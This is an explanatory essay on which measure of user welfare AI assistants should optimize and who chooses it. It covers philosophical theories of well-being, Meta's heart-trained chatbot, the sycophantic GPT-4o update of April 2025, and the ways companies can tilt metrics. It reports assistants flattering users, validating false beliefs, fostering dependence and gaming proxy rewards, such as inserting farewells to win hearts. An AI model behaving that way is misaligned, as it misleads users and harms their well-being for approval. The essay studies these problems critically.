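# Which measure of a user's welfare an AI assistant should optimize, and who gets to set it

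## What does it mean to optimize someone's welfare?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, that answers requests in ordinary language. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than a billion people using such systems each month. Many of them now ask for advice on their personal lives. Welfare, or well-being, means how well a person's life goes for that person. The textbook chapter *Wellbeing*, from the AI Safety Book, names users' welfare as a plausible overall goal for AI systems, and several companies say they pursue it.

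A company that wants its assistant to improve users' welfare needs a way to tell whether one version leaves people better off than another. This raises the questions of which measure of welfare the assistant should optimize and who gets to choose it.

### How an assistant comes to optimize anything

A developer first trains a language model on a very large amount of text, which teaches it to continue a passage plausibly. Further training then turns the model into an assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which people judge the model's answers and the developer trains a second model to predict those judgments. The predictions serve as a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes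 responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The model doesn't need to understand or want anything for this to work.

OpenAI combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting behaviour, so setting the weights means deciding what matters.

Metrics also influence an assistant after training. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares its results with the old version's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results help the company decide which version to release. Testing doesn't change the model itself, but over many releases this selection can push assistants in the same direction as a training reward would.

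Companies also use written instructions to shape how their assistants behave. They publish documents called specifications or constitutions, and generate training examples from them. A company can also put a standing text, the system prompt, before every conversation, and can change it quickly. Human feedback nevertheless remains central, according to Sharma and colleagues.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta used feedback from users to train its Meta AI chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand receives one. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then used its predictions as a third reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Three versions of the assistant differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1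 or 0.3.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the two heart-trained assistants received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, so farewells predicted hearts, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version. In one sample, an assistant answered a user's greeting with a farewell. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, though such questions can help an assistant find out what a user needs.

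### Conception, measure and proxy

In a company's plans, "welfare" can mean a conception of welfare, a measure of it, or a proxy for it. A conception is an account of what welfare consists in. A measure is a rule that turns observations of a person into a score meant to track her welfare. A proxy is something easy to observe that is used in place of what one cares about.

Suppose a company holds that welfare is happiness, which is a conception of welfare. Its measure could be the average of users' monthly ratings of their mood from 0 to 10. If it finds the questionnaire too slow and counts hearts instead, it is using a proxy.

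Each can fail even if the others are sound. Happiness may not be all that makes a life good, people may answer the questionnaire on an unusual day, and counting hearts may reward an assistant for farewells. Better data and modelling can improve a proxy, but no amount of data can show that happiness is the right goal.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts are a proxy for users' satisfaction. They preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts correlated more strongly with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They treat retention as a sign of long-term satisfaction, but they don't offer a conception of welfare, which leaves open whether satisfaction with a chatbot is part of a good life, a cause of one, or neither.

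### A user who asks every evening

A fictional user, Ruth, illustrates the differences. For five months she has been seeing a man who is warm when they meet but sometimes doesn't write for days, and who has never said whether they are a couple. Every evening she copies his latest messages into an assistant and asks what they mean. The assistant answers that he plainly cares for her and is probably busy. She feels better, gives the answer a thumbs-up, and comes back the next night.

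Real users come close to this. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had a language model classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to false beliefs, or to value judgments and actions that were not truly their own. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any topic, and in less than 1% of those about software development. The beliefs at risk of distortion were most often about what another person thought or felt. The most common mechanism was sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement with the user or praise of her. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave the worrying ones a thumbs-up more often than average.

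These figures describe potential harm, since the researchers could seldom see what people did afterwards. Severe cases of distorted belief made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% when the chat was hypothetical and by 10% when it was live. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that most people, given the choice, picked the sycophantic assistant because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because it gave better advice.

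### Three accounts of what is good for her

Whether Ruth's assistant is helping her depends partly on what welfare is. Philosophers usually follow Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) and sort theories of welfare into three families.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, weighed pleasures by their intensity and duration. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it. An old difficulty is that the pleasures of eating a hamburger and reading Shakespeare have no feeling in common. Parfit suggests that both are pleasant because the person wants each experience while having it. To judge Ruth's case, a hedonist must count the relief she feels at ten in the evening, which is all her thumbs-up reflects, as well as the worry that builds up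 during the next day and any joy or grief the relationship brings later.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that economists came to favour this view because pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. On the standard version, a desire is satisfied only if the world really is the way the person wants it to be. Parfit gives the example of someone who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they do, his life goes worse, even if he never finds out. Ruth wants the man to love her, and an answer that makes her believe he does would not satisfy that desire.

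A desire theorist must also decide which desires count. Parfit imagines a drug that gives you an intense desire for another dose every morning. The supply is free and endless, and taking the drug is neither pleasant nor painful. If welfare is the sum of all satisfied desires, whoever addicts you does you a favour, because you gain and satisfy a strong desire every day. Parfit finds that implausible and argues that global preferences, which concern a whole life or a whole stretch of it, should count instead. Almost everyone would globally prefer not to become an addict. Ruth's evenings are partly similar, because each answer satisfies her wish that night and she has another wish the next day, though unlike the addict she enjoys what she gets. But if asked about the past five months as a whole, she might say that she wants to know where she stands and to stop needing to ask.

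On an objective list theory, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent. Betrayal, manipulation and deception are among the bad things. If the man has in fact lost interest, Ruth's false belief is bad for her however content she is. Critics call such lists elitist. One reply is a composite view, which Parfit sketches without endorsing: what is good for someone is to have knowledge or love and to want it strongly, and either half alone may be worth little. A list can also include autonomy, in which case steering Ruth towards the other goods has a cost on the list itself. (The capability approach, a relative of this family, looks at what people are really free to do and be.)

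### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test case for these views in 1974. In it, a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you. Once inside, you forget that you plugged in. Nozick asked whether you would enter for the rest of your life. If welfare depends only on how life feels from within, you should. A desire theorist can advise most people to refuse, since they want to write the poem, not just seem to write it. A list theorist will point out that the machine supplies neither knowledge nor love.

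Most people refuse Nozick's original offer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% did so in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers. For decades, textbooks treated such refusals as a refutation of hedonism.

The refusals are weaker evidence than they look. About a third of the people who declined in Weijers's study had ignored the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Felipe De Brigard instead asked people whether they would leave if they learned they were already living in a machine. In one version, only 13% chose reality. People who valued reality for its own sake should choose it whether or not they were already in the machine, so the results suggest status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. De Brigard (2025) suggests in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that risk aversion also plays a part. When Weijers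 asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, 55% chose pleasure for her.

Shelly Kagan's variant avoids the bias because nobody in it has to leave their current life. A businessman is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one version he is right, and in the other they are all deceiving him for gain, but his life feels exactly the same in both. Most people judge the deceived man worse off. Some hedonists answer that this is a moral judgment, since the undeceived life contributes more to the world. That answer does little to explain Ruth's case. We can imagine two Ruths who have identical feelings and do equal good for everyone else, though one is reassured truly and the other falsely. If the second still seems worse off, something besides feeling matters to her welfare.

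Philosophers lean towards objective-list theories of welfare, but they don't all agree. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 53% accepting or leaning towards an objective list, 19% towards desire satisfaction and 13% towards hedonism, while a quarter gave some other answer. A company could cite respectable support for any of the three theories, but it could not claim that the question is settled.

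Whether the assistant is good for Ruth depends on which theory of welfare we choose. Suppose the man has lost interest, the reassurance keeps her happy for several months, and the delay won't make the end hurt more. A hedonist has to count the evenings as help. A desire theorist who focuses on her wish for a real attachment counts them as harm, and most list theorists would agree. Suppose instead that Ruth knows the assistant is guessing, wants only a pleasant half-hour, and would still endorse the habit on reflection. Now the hedonist and the desire theorist both think it does her good, while a list theorist may object that she is neglecting her friends or her own judgment. The company records the same thumbs-up and return visit in both cases.

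### Being right about her welfare and having a say in it

Even if philosophers settled on a list on which Ruth's evenings are bad for her, it would not follow that the company may steer her away from them. A doctor who is right that an operation would benefit a patient still needs her consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article says that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still forbid all paternalism, meaning overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good. John Stuart Mill, on some readings, came close to that position.

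Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to train assistants to support human flourishing, but they distinguish between a system that holds a user to her own longer-term goals, as she may ask it to, and somebody else defining those goals or enforcing them on her behalf. The difference is whether she authorized it, so the same advice from the same correct list could belong to either case. Sharma and colleagues go further, arguing that each person has to discover her own values, so an assistant that substitutes its judgments for hers risks disempowering her, however good the intention.

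A correct conception of welfare would also leave most of the measure undecided. If knowledge and friendship both belong on the list, somebody still has to decide how much friendship makes up for a false belief, whether to measure Ruth's welfare over a week or a decade, and what in a chat log counts as evidence of knowledge or friendship. At present, the company that deploys the assistant largely makes these decisions, and it may also benefit when she comes back every evening. Ruth has a stronger claim than anyone to set the standard for her own life, but if she made these decisions, she could still choose the wrong measure, such as how much reassurance she gets each night.

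## What do the companies behind today's assistants measure?

In its public statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It says that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The company also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. It tells users that its goals are aligned with theirs, because if ChatGPT really helps them, they will want it to do more and will keep subscribing.

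Measuring whether a user did what she came for is fairly respectful, since she decides what that is. OpenAI doesn't explain how it finds out. Taken literally, the standard also counts each of Ruth's evenings as a success, because she comes for reassurance and leaves with it. OpenAI would probably reject that reading, since the same statement says that when a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think the question through rather than give an answer. That may well be a good approach, but it rests on a view of what is good for the user that goes beyond her request.

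OpenAI also introduced break reminders in the statement. During a long session, a pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the timing to make the reminders feel natural. It didn't say what result would show that they work, such as shorter sessions, fewer regrets or better sleep. Ruth might never see a reminder, because she asks only one question a night.

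### When is a return visit evidence of benefit?

*Architectural Wisdom*, a 2026 paper on the goals that designers give AI systems, lists return visits to social media with clicks, shares and time on the platform as measures of engagement that leave out a user's long-term health. By that account, OpenAI has turned down some engagement metrics and kept another, return visits. There is a case for keeping it, because users can go elsewhere after a useless answer, and those who come back have already seen what the last visit gave them.

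That reasoning works only if she can tell whether the last visit helped. With a recipe or a piece of code, she usually finds out the same day. But Ruth can't check what the man was thinking, so she can judge the answer only by how it made her feel. The reasoning also requires that the assistant not be the source of her need. Someone who brings in new lab results every few months has a fresh question each time, but Ruth has the same question every evening, partly because the previous answer calmed her without settling anything. She might also return because she has fewer other options. If she has stopped ringing her friends about the man, the assistant can be the best source of comfort she has left and still have made her worse off.

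The inference gets weaker when a company uses return visits to choose between two versions of an assistant. Suppose one version suggests on the fifth evening that Ruth ask the man where they stand. She does, and has no reason to raise the subject again that month. The other version reassures her every night. Over thirty days, Ruth would visit the first version five times and the second thirty times. To prefer the second because of these numbers, the company would have to assume that the extra visits came from extra benefit. But flattery or ending each reply with a hook would also produce extra visits.

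Most return visits are probably harmless. In the study of Claude conversations, the risks were concentrated in personal topics and were rare in work such as software development. Return visits may be a decent sign of usefulness across all users but a bad one for the minority who bring personal troubles, and a company that looks only at the average won't see the difference.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month of daily use, according to a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. A company therefore can't treat heavy use as a sign that someone is doing well, although the finding doesn't show that the chatbot harmed these users,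 since lonely people may chat more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Three months before the August statement, OpenAI had released and withdrawn a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that did well on users' ratings and return visits. OpenAI says the version combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

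Engineers built many candidate versions, and the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety went on to A/B tests with real users. One, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then the product team treated daily and weekly return rates as an important measure. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track use of the product, and that some colleagues had asked why usage would matter.

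OpenAI also has staff talk at length with each new model before launch, a step it calls a "vibe check". In OpenAI's version, some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their main worry was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. By both accounts, OpenAI went with its good numbers over its testers' unease, and its launch process had no test for sycophancy even though its own published guidelines discouraged the behaviour.

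The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a soggy cereal café was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which the chatbot appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

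The rollback didn't remove the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG internally, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also included among the overly sycophantic updates. GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so if the software contributed to these cases, most of them must have involved other versions.

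In this episode, OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in training and return rates to help choose among finished versions. Neither account shows it using return visits as a training reward. The A/B test couldn't catch the fault that training had introduced, because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up ratings, namely whether people liked the model. A second metric is a useful check only if it can give a bad score when the first gives a good one. The testers' judgment was the only check of that kind here, and it could not formally block the launch.

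### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would help users who like an answer at first but later regret it. It would do less for someone like Ruth, who could report five months of satisfaction because she didn't know the answers were wrong.

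In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to notice how many people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let some users volunteer to try versions early. It would also treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy or a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. Under this rule a person's judgment can override a favourable metric, which did not happen in April. However, the company gives no score at which it would hold a model back, and it still decides whether a problem is serious enough.

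The pressure to bring people back continued. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Outside experts considered it safer, though some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A growth target isn't a training reward, and a company can meet one by making a better product, but OpenAI had now set one for the same staff who had promised to look past usage figures.

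A later, smaller sign of the same tension appears in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which record a March 2026 update that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as telling the user that she'll never believe what comes next. A released model had evidently been writing such lines, but the company doesn't explain whether they came from training on users' reactions or from something else.

### What the companies have put in writing

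Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), uses it in training Claude, and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. Claude shouldn't flatter her or encourage her to rely on it when that isn't in her genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection, as most people would if they wanted a piece of code and didn't want to learn programming. If she comes for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

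In the document, Askell and colleagues say they want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. They point out that we return to such friends because they do us good, not out of compulsion, a difference that a count of return visits can't show.

Askell and colleagues also want people to leave a conversation feeling better off. This is close to a hedonist's standard, while endorsement on reflection belongs to a desire theory, and the constitution's praise of honesty, personal growth and real connection could come from an objective-list theory. The three standards will agree for many users but may not for Ruth, and the constitution leaves Claude to weigh them against each other. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules and accept that this makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. That is reasonable for an adviser, but it is a real drawback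 for anyone who wants to check whether Anthropic is meeting its own standard, because the passages on well-being don't include a score.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), sorts instructions by authority. Rules at the highest level, called root, bind everyone, including businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. Most other instructions are defaults that users or businesses can change, partly because OpenAI wants to avoid paternalism. The October 2025 revision added a root-level section on respecting a user's ties to the real world. According to OpenAI's summary, the section discourages language that could add to isolation or emotional reliance, with examples about loneliness and relationship advice. A business that builds a companion app on these models therefore may not turn that protection off. The latest revision listed, from August 2026, clarifies how the assistant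 should relate to teenagers.

The section of OpenAI's Model Spec that bears most directly on what the company optimizes is "No other objectives", from September 2025. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier "non-beneficial" is sensible, since a student who spends two hours on algebra with ChatGPT may be spending them well. But someone has to decide which hours are beneficial, and the commitment doesn't give that decision to anyone outside the company.

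OpenAI calls the Spec a target and says its current models don't fully meet it. The Spec covers the model's behaviour but leaves out much of the surrounding product, including memory features, monitoring, break reminders and the placement of advertisements. An assistant could therefore follow the whole Spec inside a product that its maker had designed to bring people back as often as possible.

### Which figures are public?

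OpenAI publishes several kinds of figures that have some bearing on welfare. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company has charted the results by section for successive models. These scores can show that a model is drifting from the written rules, but not whether the rules are good for people.

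A second group of figures concerns emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Search Engine Journal reports that, based on internal tests and clinicians' reviews, the company found an October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI said it would expect the same behaviour of future models. The figure depends on what the company counts as a satisfactory response, and reasonable people disagree about that. Platformer quotes a model answer that OpenAI wrote for a user who prefers talking to ChatGPT over talking to people. The answer is kind and sensible about the value of other people, but it ends with a question about what makes conversations with the chatbot feel easier or better. Platformer's writer objected that this invites a dependent user to keep talking and to compliment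 the chatbot.

OpenAI has also estimated how common these problems are. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Such estimates are valuable because even a tiny percentage can represent a large number of people. But they cover only what a classifier or a reader can see in a chat, which leaves out most of a user's life.

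Researchers at other companies have published comparable work, such as Meta's paper on heart reactions and the study of Claude conversations. Neither includes a commitment to withhold a release if the numbers get worse. OpenAI has made a general promise of that sort, but its account of the April episode omits the figures an outsider would need to judge the decision: the weight on the thumbs-up signal, the size of HH's lead in the A/B test and the return rates.

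A proposal from August 2026 would close part of this gap. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for well-being, asks providers to disclose whether each mode of an assistant is optimized for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. It also asks them to report drift, meaning whether a new release is more affirming than the last one in the same scenarios. In April 2025, a published drift test would have given OpenAI's testers a measurement, not just a feeling, to consider alongside the A/B results. The test wouldn't need a theory of welfare, since it only compares one version with the next.

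### How the company gets paid

The August statement's claim that OpenAI's goals are aligned with its users' goals depends on its subscription model. Under a flat monthly fee, extra messages use computing power and bring in no revenue, so the company has a reason to prefer short, successful visits. But it receives the same fee whether a user keeps subscribing because the assistant is useful or because she can't face an evening without it.

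Replika, an app that lets people create AI friends and once ran on OpenAI's technology, shows how hard it can be to tell a great benefit from a harmful dependence. A former OpenAI researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. One could take those posts as proof of either. Some OpenAI staff at the time considered the app too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they like. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

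Advertising gives a company a reason to want more messages as well as loyal customers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on its free tier and its $8-a-month Go tier, but not on its more expensive plans. The ads would appear below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that advertisers won't influence answers or see conversations, that it doesn't optimize for time spent, and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. It also keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, though it's unclear whether Ruth's worries about a man would count as sensitive.

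NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust an assistant's accuracy if its maker trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI has promised independent answers, and if it keeps that promise, no sponsor will change what Ruth reads. But a company can still gain when she asks more questions, since each answer is another place for an advertisement. OpenAI's promise about time spent doesn't cover the number of visits or messages, and the company has said that it tracks visits. The terms of the test link messages to money fairly openly, since free users can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

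Assistants that act for the user change the incentive again. OpenAI's August statement mentions an agent that can book a doctor's appointment or plan a birthday party while the user is away from the app. Time spent in the app is then a poor measure of both the company's success and the user's, so the company loses little by dropping it. If a company takes a fee on its agent's purchases, it earns more when the user buys more, even when she would have been better off buying nothing. OpenAI's advertising principles cover answers, privacy and the user's choice over advertisements, but they don't mention purchases that an agent makes for her.

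## How can a welfare measure come to serve the company that sets it?

A company can get a welfare score that suits it without falsifying anything. Someone has to decide which aspects of a person's life count, how to weight them, whom to ask and when, what to compare the answers with, how to combine different people's results, and what to do about people who leave. Most of these decisions have several defensible answers, and the company can choose the one that favours its product each time. Its staff may not notice they are doing this, because people look harder for mistakes in a disappointing result than in a welcome one.

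In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) want developers to state whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period, according to which values, and how the benefits and harms are distributed. The paper describes how the recommendation systems behind social media and video sites moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value". Platforms then mostly measured that value as long-term retention, so their stated aim changed much more than their metrics did.

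### What to ask, whom and when

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long randomized trial of an AI well-being tool. Among people who used the tool, the overall score for positive emotion didn't change, though one part of it, calm, rose slightly while another, vigour, stayed flat. The researchers reported all of this, but a company could leave out the rest and truthfully advertise that its users became calmer. Even a useless product can produce such a result by chance. If it is tested on twenty unrelated aspects of well-being, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the probability that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

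Choosing different aspects to measure can also reverse a ranking. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), each participant worked with one of four versions of an assistant. The most objective version was much better than the others at sticking to a correct answer under pressure, but participants rated it lowest for respect and satisfaction. The quality of their finished writing didn't differ significantly between versions.

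The people who give feedback are rarely a representative sample of users. Sharma and colleagues warn that Claude users who rate responses with a thumbs up or down may differ from users in general. A company could survey its paying subscribers instead, but they have already decided that the product is worth the money. In Ruth's case, the company could ask her and not the friends she no longer rings, and few people would call that dishonest.

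Changes in well-being and AI optimization happen on different timescales, which *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024) lists among the obstacles to designing for well-being. A company may want to choose between two versions of an assistant this week, when the effect on someone's marriage or career won't be clear for a year. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% followed its advice. A company that measured only this could report success, even though these participants' well-being didn't improve.

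Waiting helps only if the user finds out what happened. The rated Claude conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average when the user regretted sending a message the assistant had written, but more than average when the user had come to believe something false.

A company can also choose which comparison to make. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days. Some used a model that had information about them from earlier sessions or a questionnaire, and others used one that had none. Repeated use changed how useful and how close the model seemed more than personalization did. A company that gave everyone a memory feature and compared the fifth day with the first could therefore credit the feature with an effect of repeated use.

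In the well-being trial, loneliness fell during the semester even among students without the tool, though it fell faster among those who had it. A before-and-after comparison would have credited the tool with the whole drop. Even with a control group, somebody has to decide what that group does. Ruth's evenings with the assistant may look good compared with worrying alone, but perhaps not compared with ringing a friend.

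### Two assistants and four numbers

Suppose a company has to choose between assistants A and B. It has scored both from 0 to 1 on four aspects. (The figures are invented.)

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Weekly return | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Progress after eight weeks | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Confidence in deciding alone | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, B scores higher than A, 0.625 to 0.60. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in the order of the table, A scores higher, 0.71 to 0.62. The company could reasonably defend the second set of weights by arguing that approval is the user's own verdict, while progress is hard to measure and confidence is even harder.

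The shift doesn't need to be that large. If approval and return evenly split a combined weight *w*, and progress and confidence evenly split the rest, A scores 0.85*w* + 0.35(1 − *w*) and B scores 0.60*w* + 0.65(1 − *w*). They tie when *w* is 6/11, or about 0.545. Equal weighting puts *w* at 0.50, so raising it to 0.55 makes A win. Few outsiders would object to a change of five percentage points, and they would have no reason to look for one unless they knew it had changed the result.

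A company can also favor itself through how it combines users' scores. Suppose 95 users each gain one point of well-being and five each lose ten. The company could truthfully report that average well-being rose by 0.45 points and that 95% of users are better off, even though its product badly hurt one user in twenty. Following the majority's preference raises a related problem. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 54.6% of 500 people preferred the sycophantic assistant after also trying a neutral and a challenging one. A company that followed that majority would give the sycophantic style to everyone, including the 45% who chose another.

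A welfare measure can also leave out people who stop using the product. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the month-long ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT began with 2,539 participants and ended with 981. Researchers can't make people stay, and they disclosed both numbers, but a company reporting on its "active users" may never mention those who left.

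Leaving out the users who left could change whether A or B wins, even with equal weights. Suppose 80% of A's users stay for eight weeks and average 0.475 on progress, while the 20% who gave up average 0.1. Half of B's users stay and average 0.5, while the other half leave because they got what they needed and average 0.7. Across all users, progress is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, as in the table. If the company counts only the people who stayed, those figures become 0.475 and 0.5, and A wins overall by about 0.62 to 0.60. The company has applied the same rule to both products, but the rule excludes the people who gave up on A and the people who left B because it had helped them.

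### The Goodhart effect and the moving measure

A measure can also go wrong even if nobody changes it. In the Goodhart effect, the link between a proxy and its goal weakens once the proxy becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a very simple case, M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal, M is the measure, and ξ is the error between them. If G and ξ are independent and both follow a bell curve centred on zero, the expected value of G for a given score is M multiplied by Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)), where Var is the variance, or spread. If the two variances are equal, a version that scores two points above average can be expected to be only one point better. Picking the highest scorer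 is still the right decision.

This changes if huge errors, though rare, are more common than huge true benefits. M and G can then be negatively correlated among the very highest scores, so pushing the measure further harms the goal. For example, a few replies might win enormous approval by telling people in distress what they long to hear. A company that picks the top handful out of millions would mostly pick those. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They find the same kind of effect when extreme values of both are rare, but they also construct a case with frequent large errors in which over-optimization occurs.

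A proxy can fail for other reasons. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes a list by Manheim and Garrabrant, which includes proxies that stop tracking the goal at extremes, correlate with the goal without causing it, or are deliberately gamed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example of the second kind. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, but a model rewarded for length can write longer answers that are no better. Meta's assistant, with its extra farewells, had a similar fault.

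All this can happen to a company that sincerely wants to help, as may have been the case when thumbs-up ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Self-serving redefinition is different because the company changes the measure itself, as when A loses under equal weights and the company then finds reasons for new ones. This happens without A learning to game the measure.

Self-serving changes to a welfare measure are hard to tell from honest ones, because the remedy for a gamed measure is to change it. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* argues that a metric may have a limited useful life and that its owner must remain free to replace it. That seems right, but it also gives a company an acceptable excuse to change the measure whenever it likes. An outsider can get some evidence of the company's motives by checking whether it announced the new rule before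 it knew the results, whether it still publishes the old score beside the new one, and whether any revision has ever made its own product look worse.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

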